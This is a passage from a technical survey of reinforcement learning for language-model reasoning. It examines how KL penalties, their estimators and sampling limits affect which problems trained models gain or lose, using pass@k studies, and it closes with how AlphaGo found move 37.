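These runs are the best evidence here for the sampling limit. The starting model, algorithm, penalty weight and hard test were the same in each run, and success depended on whether the other training problems made correct answers to the hard ones common enough to sample. The runs also support the argument that learning on easy prompts can raise the chance of success on hard ones through shared weights. The prover trained only on five-branch graphs is an especially clear case, because it solved about 65% of the hard problems without training on any of them.

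Whether the model learned a new skill depends on how broadly we define the skill. The starting model already solved the smallest graphs about one time in five, so it could read a list of connections and follow a short path. Training made it follow long paths reliably and search many branches. The starting model could already do some parts of the complete solution, although the whole never appeared in its samples. Prakash and Buvanesh similarly suggest that the model learns reusable sequences of actions from easy problems, so it no longer has to find a long answer one token at a time.

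The method still requires some easier problem that the starting model can sometimes solve. The experiment used only one small model and one artificial task, and mathematics or programming problems may not break down into reusable steps as neatly. Prakash and Buvanesh mention that Sun and colleagues used a similar strategy to overcome zero rewards in concurrent work on programming algorithms.

### Training with and without reverse KL

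Li and colleagues varied the penalty instead. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on competition problems from the MATH dataset for 700 steps, with β set to either 0 or 0.04. They also tried skew reverse KL, the capped version of the penalty, with β = 0.04 and a mixing parameter α of 0.8.

They also ran tests outside mathematics. TruthfulQA tests whether a model picks the true answer to questions that people often get wrong. They used the part of SelfAware that contains questions with no known answer, where a model earns credit for admitting that it does not know. For calibration, they drew ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and treated the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

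| Qwen2.5-3B trained with GRPO | MATH, pass@4 | TruthfulQA | SelfAware | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.410 | 0.489 | 0.372 | 0.102 |
| No penalty | 0.610 | 0.350 | 0.249 | 0.210 |
| Reverse KL | 0.510 | 0.480 | 0.351 | 0.125 |
| Skew reverse KL | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.355 | 0.132 |

Reverse KL halved the gain on MATH and prevented most of the damage elsewhere. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with two variants of GRPO. The penalty lowered the MATH score from 0.66 to 0.57 with DAPO and from 0.70 to 0.59 with GSPO. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO scored 0.724 on MATH without the penalty, 0.602 with reverse KL and 0.699 with the skew version. Its TruthfulQA scores, in the same order, were 0.412, 0.576 and 0.557.

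Only the penalty changed between these runs, so they isolate its effect on the final scores, but they do not show that it put any solution out of reach. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so at β = 0.04 the odds formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(2/0.04) = exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. The best policy would therefore almost always solve any training problem that the starting model solved once in 10²⁰ attempts, and even rare solutions to MATH problems are far more common than that.

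The lower score is therefore probably due to how training proceeded rather than where the optimum lies. One reason may be that the advantages in a GRPO group average to zero, so their effects partly cancel, while the penalty steadily pulls the policy back towards the reference. Even a weak pull could slow learning considerably over 700 steps. A longer run or several values of β would help test this, but Li and colleagues used only one value above zero.

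The penalty's effect also depends on how the KL is estimated. Li and colleagues use the log-ratio of each sampled token, known as K1, and give a gradient that matches reverse KL between next-token distributions. They trained in verl but do not say whether the code put the penalty in the reward or in the loss. The penalty clearly affected the scores, so the code probably did not use K1 as a loss, which would have applied no penalty on average.

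### What the skew penalty relaxed

Li and colleagues attribute the recovery on MATH to capping the penalty on improbable reasoning steps. But with α = 0.8, skew reverse KL also relaxes the penalty on ordinary steps. The table gives a token's push factor relative to that of a token whose probability has not changed. A negative factor raises the token's probability.

| Policy probability ÷ reference probability | Reverse KL | Skew reverse KL, α = 0.8 |
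| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −0.52 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | −2.3 |

At this setting the penalty barely resists any increase in probability, whether the token was rare or common under the reference, but it still resists large decreases. The MATH results therefore do not show that the ordinary penalty had held back very rare steps in particular. A run using ordinary reverse KL with a smaller β would have been a useful control, because it would also have weakened the resistance to increases.

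The results suggest that resisting decreases in probability is enough to preserve most of the model's truthfulness. With the skew penalty, TruthfulQA fell only from 0.489 to 0.465, compared with 0.350 with no penalty. Raising α to 0.9 brought no further gain on MATH (0.592) and lowered TruthfulQA slightly, to 0.458. The intermediate setting, α = 0.4, gave 0.562 on MATH and 0.472 on TruthfulQA. The tables don't show the spread across repeated runs, so small differences between settings may be noise.

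### Sweeping β and the estimator

Shah and colleagues tested β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, using K1 and K3 in either the reward or the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, with five rollouts per prompt and fresh rollouts for every update. A correct answer earned 1. With K1 in the reward, the odds formula gives these success rates for the best policy:

| Starting success rate | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
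| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.7% | 22% | 99.6% | above 99.9% |
| 10% | 23% | 76% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 50% | 73% | 97% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

The sweep thus covers weights at which even the ideal policy would often fail. With K1 in the reward, training was stable and smaller values of β gave higher scores, as the formula predicts. Larger values also gave lower scores on tests outside mathematics, in college physics, chemistry and biology. These runs isolate the effect of the penalty better than the comparison by Li and colleagues, because they vary the penalty's weight and use an estimator with the correct gradient. But Shah and colleagues did not group problems by starting success rate, so the results do not show whether the penalty did the most harm where solutions were rarest.

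K3 as a loss was also stable, and again a smaller β worked better. K3 in the reward, however, led to partial or complete collapse at every β. K1 as a loss behaved like no penalty in the stable runs, as expected, but in other runs the noise it added made training unstable. With Llama, this happened at every β except 0.1.

K1 in the reward did better than K3 as a loss. With Qwen at β = 0.05, K1's average scores were 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on the science tests, in relative terms. With Llama, they were 16% and 4% higher. This is some evidence against the idea that a steep penalty on unfamiliar outputs is the main limit on these models. The push against such outputs has no upper limit with K1 in the reward but does with K3 as a loss, so the idea predicts the opposite result.

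One possible explanation is that K3 as a loss, which follows forward KL at each token, preserves the reference model's mistakes along with the rest of its behavior. Shah and colleagues found that it kept the forward KL from the reference lower, while K1 in the reward produced a less varied policy, but they note that these measurements do not by themselves explain the difference in scores. Changing the estimator at a fixed β alters both the strength and the direction of the penalty, so this comparison does not isolate the penalty's strength or its effect on rare outputs.

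Shah and colleagues also tested each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient for K3 as well as K1. After 150 steps at β = 0.1, every version with a correct gradient did better than K3 in the loss alone. K1 in the reward alone scored highest on mathematics, and K3 in both places scored highest on the science tests.

They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on CodeIO, in which a model predicts a program's output from its input or the reverse, without running the program. Training with no penalty worked better there than any of the four placements at β = 0.1.

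### When a penalty helps

In asynchronous training, one program generates rollouts while another updates the policy, so the rollouts come from a version that is several updates old. This saves time but makes training less stable. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a number puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. Training was unstable without a penalty, but K1 in the reward and K3 as a loss both stabilised it with β at only 0.005. They saw the same pattern with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10.

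At β = 0.005, the multiplier on the odds of success is exp(200), or about 10⁸⁷. A penalty this light excludes almost no output that training could sample, yet it was enough to keep the policy from drifting. Stability and access to rare solutions therefore need not conflict. These runs isolate the effect of including the penalty, but they measure only its effect on stability.

A penalty can also limit the damage from learning mainly from failures. Li and colleagues ran GRPO with only the updates from below-average answers. The 3-billion-parameter model's MATH score fell from 0.41 to 0.29 without a penalty, but only to 0.40 with a reverse-KL penalty. When they used only the updates from above-average answers, the model scored higher without the penalty (0.50) than with it (0.45). Lowering the probability of every token in a wrong answer also makes the answer's correct steps and ordinary grammar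 less likely. The penalty limits this by pulling the model back towards the reference model.

Prakash and Buvanesh saw a similar effect when they applied best-of-N-aware fine-tuning to the graphs with five branches and five points per path. With β fixed at 0.001, the answers grew longer and turned into repeated characters, which Prakash and Buvanesh attribute to very large updates against failed answers. Starting β at 0.1 and lowering it to 0.001 prevented the breakdown, but the success rate stayed at zero. Ordinary Dr. GRPO could learn these graphs, so the failure came from best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rather than from a lack of successes to sample.

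### A lighter penalty on hard prompts

A single β gives the penalty the same weight on every prompt, whereas maximising pass@k in effect lowers the penalty on prompts the policy rarely solves. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* bases a training method, KAPPO, on this result. Before training, KAPPO samples 30 answers to each prompt from the starting model and uses the share that succeed to set that prompt's penalty or rescale its reward.

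Only one version, @k-DPO, changes the penalty directly. During training it samples eight answers to a prompt, picks the best and the worst, and applies the DPO loss to the pair with the prompt's own β. For k = 2 and a base weight of 0.0002, one of the values that the researchers tried, the pass@k formula gives these weights:

| Successes in 30 starting answers | Penalty weight for the prompt |
| --- | --- |
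| 0 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.097 |
| 15 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 0.26 |

The weight increases almost a thousandfold from zero successes to one, then rises slowly. The researchers tried values of 0.01 to 0.05 for ordinary DPO. At this base weight, @2-DPO applies a heavier penalty than ordinary DPO to every prompt with a recorded success and a far lighter penalty to prompts without one.

Luck plays a large part in which prompts get the light penalty. A prompt that the starting model solves 1% of the time has a 74% chance of showing no success in 30 answers. With no successes, its penalty weight will be 0.0001, but with one, the weight will be about 0.1. A larger sample would reduce this problem but require generating more answers.

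A lighter penalty does not produce the first success either. If all eight answers to a prompt fail, the best and worst have the same reward, so the code gives the pair zero weight. The change in β matters only after a correct answer appears.

The researchers trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT and Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH and tested them on the 2026 AIME, a harder competition held after both models were released. Ordinary DPO improved success mainly when the model had few attempts at each problem, and @2-DPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew, which fits the theory. But the result does not isolate the benefit of a lighter penalty on hard prompts, because the researchers searched different ranges of base weights for the two methods, and @2-DPO changed the penalty on easy and hard prompts at once.

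Another version, @k-A\*PO, keeps β fixed and gives success more weight on hard prompts. For rewards of 0 and 1, this has the same best policy as changing the penalty. A\*PO, the underlying method, trains the policy to match the best policy's log-ratios and needs only one new answer per prompt at each step. Training with k = 2 or 4 usually lowered single-attempt accuracy somewhat and raised accuracy over many attempts. On the hardest MATH problems, @k-A\*PO performed about as well as PKPO, a dedicated pass@k method that needs at least k new answers per prompt.

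In the same test, GRPO with no KL penalty performed much like A\*PO with k = 1, and its advantage over the starting model also shrank as the number of attempts grew. Training therefore concentrated on solutions that were already common even without the penalty.

The researchers found the same trade-off in programming. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on LeetCode problems, rewarding each program by the share of test cases it passed, and tested it on hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Ordinary training usually did best with one attempt, but the starting model eventually caught up as attempts increased. Training with k above 1 kept a larger advantage over the starting model. Some of these runs used @k-GRPO, which has no KL penalty, so their improvement came entirely from the changed reward.

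### Protecting uncommon tokens

Training can also remove useful steps that the starting model takes occasionally. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, studied words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a change of approach in a solution. During GRPO training, the model stopped producing these words when their probability was low. It came to produce them mostly when their probability was high, and they no longer led to alternative approaches.

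A general bonus for more varied token choices also raised the probability of irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine", and it lowered scores. On Qwen3-14B-Base, GRPO averaged 50.4% on five mathematics tests with the bonus and 57.4% without it. On Qwen2.5-32B, it averaged 23.3% with the bonus and 48.6% without it.

Huang, Xu and colleagues therefore designed a more selective penalty, Lp-Reg. At each position, it filters out every token whose probability is less than 2% of the most probable token's, then rescales the remaining probabilities. It penalises the forward KL divergence from this filtered distribution to the policy. The penalty applies only where the sampled token is among the least probable 1% in the batch (0.5% for the larger model), was not filtered out, and belongs to an answer with a negative advantage.

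With fresh rollouts for every update, Lp-Reg averaged 60.2% on the smaller model, compared with 57.5% for the best competing method, and 52.5% on the larger model, compared with 51.5%. With older rollouts, Lp-Reg scored slightly below the best alternative on both models. These are each method's best scores during training, which tend to overstate the performance of methods whose results fluctuate. The most impressive result may be that a run on the larger model stayed stable for 3,000 steps.

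Lp-Reg tests whether preserving uncommon steps helps, but it does not isolate either of the two limits. Its filtered distribution comes from the policy itself, so it does not vary the penalty for leaving a fixed reference model, and it does not change how often the starting model succeeds. The tokens it protects are also not very rare. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.9, the filter removes every token below 0.018, which would include a valuable step with a probability of 0.001.

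It is less clear that Lp-Reg works by protecting these tokens. Let S be the total probability of the tokens that pass the filter. Each has probability π/S in the filtered distribution, so with fresh rollouts the forward KL is

Σ (π/S) ln((π/S)/π) = ln(1/S)

The penalty depends only on S. If the removed tokens hold 3% of the probability, the penalty is 0.03, regardless of how the other 97% is divided. The gradient moves probability from the removed tokens to the kept ones, but it does not specifically favor "wait" over a more common word. Some of the benefit may therefore come from suppressing irrelevant tokens. Consistent with this, training collapsed when Huang, Xu and colleagues removed the filter.

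They also tried reverse KL in place of forward KL, and it performed much worse. They attribute this to reverse KL forcing the policy to imitate the filtered distribution too closely. But the filter sets the removed tokens' probabilities to exactly zero, which makes the full reverse KL infinite, so the code must have approximated it.

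## What released reasoning models gained and lost

Studies of released models compare the problems a model could solve before training with those it can solve afterwards. This measures the effect of a whole training recipe, whereas small experiments can change one setting at a time. Several of the released models, including some trained without a KL penalty, became able to solve some problems and unable to solve others.

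### What the recipes do about the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a training method with no KL penalty. Its developers argue that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long solutions moves far from its starting point anyway. Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO reached 50% on AIME 2024, a test of 30 competition problems, compared with 30% for plain GRPO.

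DAPO still restrains rare tokens through clipping, which stops a batch from raising a token's probability beyond a set multiple of its value at sampling. With the usual multiple of 1.2, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. DAPO uses 1.28, so a rare token needs at least 19 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.9, compared with 25 at the usual setting. Clipping slows a rare token's rise but doesn't prevent it. DAPO also discards every prompt on which all sixteen rollouts fail, since they give no training signal.

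*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) kept the penalty, with β = 0.001, and replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps. Over 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version without supervised fine-tuning, improved its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. At this β, which most of the path-finding runs also used, the penalty rules out almost nothing. Sampling limited the run much more, because it drew about 5.3 million outputs in total but only about 26 per question (1.6 passes with sixteen outputs each). A solution with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 2.5% chance of appearing in 26 outputs.

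NVIDIA's ProRL models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that could already write long solutions. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on the released model, gives a penalty weight β of 0.0001. The developers think dropping the penalty suits models with no earlier fine-tuning. For a model that already reasons coherently, they think it is better to keep the penalty, because it stabilises training and keeps the outputs varied. They also found that the KL term could dominate the loss and shrink the updates, so they reset the reference model and the optimiser when validation scores fell or levelled off. This has much the same effect as lowering β.

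*Scaling Up RL* gives the K3 formula for ProRL's penalty, but Liu and colleagues report that ProRL used K2 as a loss. Because the penalty's weight is so small, the choice matters mainly for tokens that the policy has made much less likely than they were under the reference model, where K3's gradient becomes very large.

These recipes, and the more recent GLM-5 and Kimi K3, use a KL weight between zero and 0.001. A penalty this small cannot outweigh the reward for any solution that appears in a few thousand samples.

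### When the starting model overtakes the trained one

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. It used large values of k to measure how many problems a model can solve at least once in a realistic number of attempts.

On mathematics, programming and questions about images, trained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters did better than their starting models with one attempt, but as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more than the trained one at k = 128. Models trained with DAPO or another recipe, Oat-Zero, were nearly 30% ahead at k = 1, and their starting models still overtook them. Since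 DAPO has no KL penalty, the penalty cannot explain its result.

Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve, and that the starting model sets the upper bound on what it can solve. As evidence, they show that the starting models give fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models write. This evidence concerns how likely the starting models are to write those solutions, not which outputs have nonzero probability (the models' support).

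The ProRL paper claimed the opposite, that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can do. Wu and colleagues summarise its argument as saying that the starting model overtakes the trained one in areas where the starting model was already well trained, while training can add a great deal elsewhere. Four of ProRL's authors also worked with Wu on *The Invisible Leash*, which tests the ProRL models one question at a time.

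### Questions kept, gained and lost

Pass@k is an average, so it stays the same if a trained model solves ten new questions but can no longer solve ten old ones. Wu and colleagues therefore sorted questions by whether each model produced at least one correct answer. They sampled 4,096 or 8,192 answers to each mathematics question, and 1,024 or 2,048 to each question on other subjects, including science, programming and general knowledge.

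| Trained model | Both solve | Gained | Lost | Neither solves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model still solved at least 93% of the questions its starting model had solved, but each lost more questions than it gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 48 questions, 39 of them outside mathematics, which fits the claim that there is more to gain where the starting model is weaker. However, 113 of the 175 questions it lost were also outside mathematics.

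Some of the losses look more like forgotten facts than lost reasoning. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the starting model answered 101 of 433 questions correctly within 2,048 attempts. ProRL-1.5B-v1 answered 75 of those and three new ones. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that on other factual tests, trained models had a clear lead with up to 64 attempts, but the lead narrowed as the number approached 256. Training can therefore make many facts easier to recall while making a few too unlikely to recall in practice.

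Puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection that ProRL used in training, show how much the result depends on the number of attempts. The table gives pass@k for one attempt and for the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues report for each puzzle.

| Puzzle | Start, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Most attempts | Start | ProRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
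| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet, a planning puzzle | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On hard graph colouring, the trained model solved no puzzles that the starting model could not solve. But where the starting model had needed up to 2,048 attempts to find a solution, the trained model found one almost every time, which is a large practical gain.

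The starting model could already solve most graph-colouring puzzles with 20 points, although its single-attempt score is zero. It solves 90% of them within 4,096 attempts, which would correspond to a success rate of about 1 in 1,800 per attempt if all the puzzles were equally hard for it. Training raised the single-attempt rate to 88%. Sampling can easily find solutions that occur once in 1,800 attempts, and a light penalty allows training to amplify them.

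On leg counting, by contrast, ProRL reached 30% with two attempts and was still at 30% after 1,024, so the extra attempts almost never produced new correct answers. The starting model kept improving with more attempts and passed it.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the gains may come from combining steps the starting model could already perform, or from writing answers in the required format. They had to clean up many of the starting model's answers before marking them, for example by converting fractions and adding spaces between digits. The gains on Boxnet and the 20-point colouring puzzles remained after this clean-up.

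### Supervised training from the same start

Reinforcement learning can leave a model unable to answer questions it could answer before, but not necessarily because any further training would do the same. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset in two ways, with the reinforcement learning method DAPO and with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce the dataset's solutions. They then drew 256 answers to each test question.

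| Test | Supervised: gained | Supervised: lost | DAPO: gained | DAPO: lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AMC 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| MATH500 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Minerva | 28 | 18 | 12 | 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 49 | 25 | 25 | 61 |

Over these five tests, supervised training gained 97 questions and lost 46, while DAPO gained 45 and lost 110. On a sixth test, AIME 2024, the supervised model solved as many problems as the starting model, and DAPO solved one more. DAPO was often better with few attempts. On Minerva, it answered 41% of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 36% for the supervised model, but with 256 attempts it solved 55%, compared with 67% for the supervised model.

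The supervised model's advantage at large k is consistent with the sampling limit. The supervised model can learn from solutions it would almost never have written, whereas DAPO can learn only from its own rollouts. This limit explains why DAPO gained less, but not why it failed on 110 questions that the starting model could solve.

### What a count of solved questions can prove

A question with no correct answer in 8,192 samples may still have a success rate above zero. Setting the chance of no success in n samples, (1 − s)ⁿ, equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound on the success rate s at 95% confidence:

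s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is about 0.037%, or 1 in 2,700, for 8,192 samples and 1.2% for the 256 samples in the comparison with supervised training. The starting model may therefore solve a "gained" question once in 10,000 attempts, and the trained model may still solve a "lost" question that often.

With β = 0.0001 and a reward of 1 for success, ProRL's penalty prevents the best policy from usually succeeding on a question only if the reference model's probability of success is below about 10⁻⁴³⁴³. No feasible number of samples could confirm a probability that low, so sampling can't show that the penalty has put a question out of reach.

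Chance can also make a question count as gained or lost. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, about a third of runs of 8,192 samples will contain no success. Comparing two identical models would therefore show some gains and losses, in roughly equal numbers. ProRL-1.5B-v2's 48 gains and 175 losses are far too uneven for chance to explain. Chance could explain Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B's 16 gains and 23 losses, since 39 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about one time in three.

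A correct final answer can also follow faulty reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 uniformly random guesses would include the right one more than 99.9% of the time. Real models do not guess uniformly, but a starting model usually gives a wider spread of answers than a trained one, so it has more chances to be right by luck. This would make the losses from training look larger than they are.

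Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to the hardest questions each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six for the starting model, excluding one unclear case, and four of six for the trained model. Lucky guesses are very unlikely to pass a full set of program tests, yet ProRL-1.5B-v1 still lost 21 questions and gained 10 on one version of LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Luck probably explains some of the lost questions, but not most.

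The counts alone do not identify which part of a recipe caused a loss, because ProRL and DAPO differ from their starting points in data, clipping, sampling temperature and length of training as well as in their treatment of the penalty. Wu and colleagues say that finding the cause would require experiments that change these parts separately.

### Re-tests in 2026

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, examined whether the published crossings could be noise. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k come from the same samples, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang computed a single confidence band for the difference between the curves over the whole range of k. A crossing counted only if the band lay entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

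Tests of nine public models, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, gave little support for a crossing. Only one model met the standard, narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for testing many models. All four models that Yue and colleagues had used appeared to cross, but three failed the test. The crossings may still be real. For ProRL at 16,000 tokens, Yang estimated that a test of this size would detect the loss only 21% of the time.

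The token limit can also create or hide a crossing, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model ran out of tokens on 31% of its answers, compared with 12% for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained from it, and there was no crossing. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, far fewer of the starting model's answers were cut short, and there was a clear crossing on the same questions.

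Yang then tested models on 1,060 new competition problems, with a 32,000-token limit and 128 answers per problem. DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B both did better than their starting models with one attempt but worse with many. ProRL was 11.4 percentage points ahead with one attempt and 2.1 points behind with 128. Two models with 7 billion parameters, AceReason and Skywork-OR1, showed no clear loss. Wu and colleagues recorded small net losses in mathematics for both at 8,192 samples, so 128 samples may be too few to reveal a loss. Skywork-OR1 also ran out of tokens more often than its starting model in Yang's test, which may account for some of the questions it lost.

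There is less evidence for larger models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. On a test with 30 problems, that drop would amount to one problem. The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters, and the apparent loss for the one in Yang's re-test was borderline. It is therefore unclear whether the largest reasoning models lose the ability to solve some problems in this way.

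Not every training schedule produces losses. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) finds that choosing training problems near the edge of a model's ability often improved pass@k at both small and large k, while ordinary training gave less consistent results at k = 256. Many of those comparisons use 30-problem tests, where one problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

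### Why the exact optimum loses nothing

The support proof does not predict any of these losses, because it concerns outputs that the reference model never produces, and the reference model did solve the lost questions.

When rewards are simply right or wrong, the formula for the best policy predicts no losses. The best policy multiplies the odds of success on every question by exp(1/β), which is greater than 1, so pass@k cannot fall at any k, as Wu and colleagues prove. This also holds in the limit as β approaches zero, where the policy produces only correct answers, in their original proportions.

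The prediction is strongest for the models with the lightest penalties. Suppose the starting model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts. With a heavy penalty of β = 1, the best policy would solve it about once in 3,000 attempts. With ProRL's weight of 0.0001, it would solve it practically every time. ProRL's losses therefore depart greatly from the optimum of its own objective.

The proof assumes that the policy can choose a separate distribution for each question and that evaluation samples directly from the policy. However, Wu, Yue and Yang all used top-p sampling, which removes the least probable tokens. If training makes a useful token slightly rarer, this truncation can remove it completely. To test for this, Yang took 22 questions that ProRL never solved in an earlier evaluation and drew 4,352 more answers, about half of them without truncation. The model still failed every time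 on 13 of the questions, so truncation cannot explain all the losses.

The objective covers only the training questions, so any change in the model's answers to the test questions depends on how updates to the shared weights carry over.

### How training can make a solvable question harder

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, uses a model to show how sharing can cause losses. The policy in this model chooses among solution strategies with the same probabilities for every question, and training favours the strategies that succeed most often on average.

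Suppose strategy A solves 90% of questions and strategy B solves only the other 10%. The policy initially chooses A 90% of the time and B otherwise, so its average accuracy is 82%, and with 100 attempts it solves nearly every question. If training raises A's share to 99.9%, average accuracy rises to 89.9%. But the policy now solves a question that needs B only once in 1,000 attempts on average, so 100 attempts solve fewer than a tenth of those questions, and pass@100 falls from nearly 100% to 91%.

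Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some questions, any update that raises average accuracy must make at least one question harder. With a separate policy for each question and exact gradients, no question gets harder. The paper's title overstates the result, because a real model can recognise many kinds of question and choose its method accordingly. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every question, even a policy that cannot tell questions apart can improve without making any question harder. The theorem does not establish how closely real models resemble the case where some question must get harder.

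In Yang's measurements on individual questions, the starting model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems 14 times in 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. The pattern was the same in both halves of the attempts, so it was not sampling noise.

One explanation is that training sharpens the model's answers, making common ones more common whether or not they are right. Suppose sharpening squares the probability of each answer and then rescales, and the correct answer starts at 10% on two questions. On the first question, the errors are spread over 90 answers with 1% each, and the correct answer rises to 53%. On the second, one wrong answer starts at 50% and another 40 have 1% each. The correct answer then falls to 4%, and the common wrong answer rises to 95%.

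This fits the questions that ProRL and DeepScaleR lost. Each model failed all 128 attempts at 33 of Yang's 1,060 problems, though the starting model had solved each of these at least once. More than 99% of these attempts ended normally with a stated answer, and a single wrong answer made up over half of them. In about half the cases, it was also the starting model's most common wrong answer. These repeated wrong answers are better evidence than the result Yang emphasises, that the crossing disappears when the 33 questions are left out. That result has to hold at k = 128, because the 33 are by definition all the questions lost.

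ProRL's errors on these questions were also hard to reverse. Yang gave the model the opening of a correct solution written by the starting model and let it continue. The model never reached the right answer from the first 128 tokens, and it did so only 17% of the time from the first 4,096, which in many cases were nearly the whole solution.

Losses can also keep growing after accuracy stops improving. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, single-attempt accuracy on two mathematics tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Wu and colleagues saw a similar trend when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO. The model had gained 13 OlympiadBench questions and lost 22 after 30 steps, and had gained 5 and lost 61 after 300 steps.

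Yang's controlled runs come closest to testing whether the penalty matters. Yang trained four models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, three with a penalty weight of 0.001 and one with 0.0001, and tested them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts. All four fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts and ended 10 to 17 problems behind. Only one of these crossings met Yang's standard, and none of the final deficits was statistically clear. A supervised model trained from the same start finished a clear 24 problems ahead. With the same group size, reducing the penalty weight tenfold only moved the crossing from 214 to 216 attempts.

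Both weights are very light, so these runs do not test a heavy penalty. But even at heavier weights, reverse KL barely penalizes a policy for dropping rare outputs. At β = 0.1, the penalty for losing a solution that the reference finds once in 1,000 attempts is about 0.0001.

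## Games in which the better moves lay outside human play

Tests of language models mostly compare answers with ones that people already know, so they reveal little about better answers that people rarely or never produce. A game's result measures a player's strength however unusual the moves are, so researchers can check whether a player becomes stronger or weaker when it departs from human play.

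### How AlphaGo found move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that the move felt like a mistake to the announcers and many of the players present. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, presumably an estimate from AlphaGo's own model of human play. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won, so a human can play a move this improbable.

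Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe the slightly earlier version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion. They trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move, which it did correctly 57% of the time. They then trained a copy of it by self-play, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and without the KL penalty that developers use for language models. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. They also trained a separate value network on self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position.

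During a match, AlphaGo ran many simulations of how the game might continue. At each step, a simulation followed the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + k × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations in which AlphaGo has tried move a, n(a) is the number of those simulations, and N is the total for all moves. P(a) is the move's probability under the human-move network, and k is a constant. When the simulations ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

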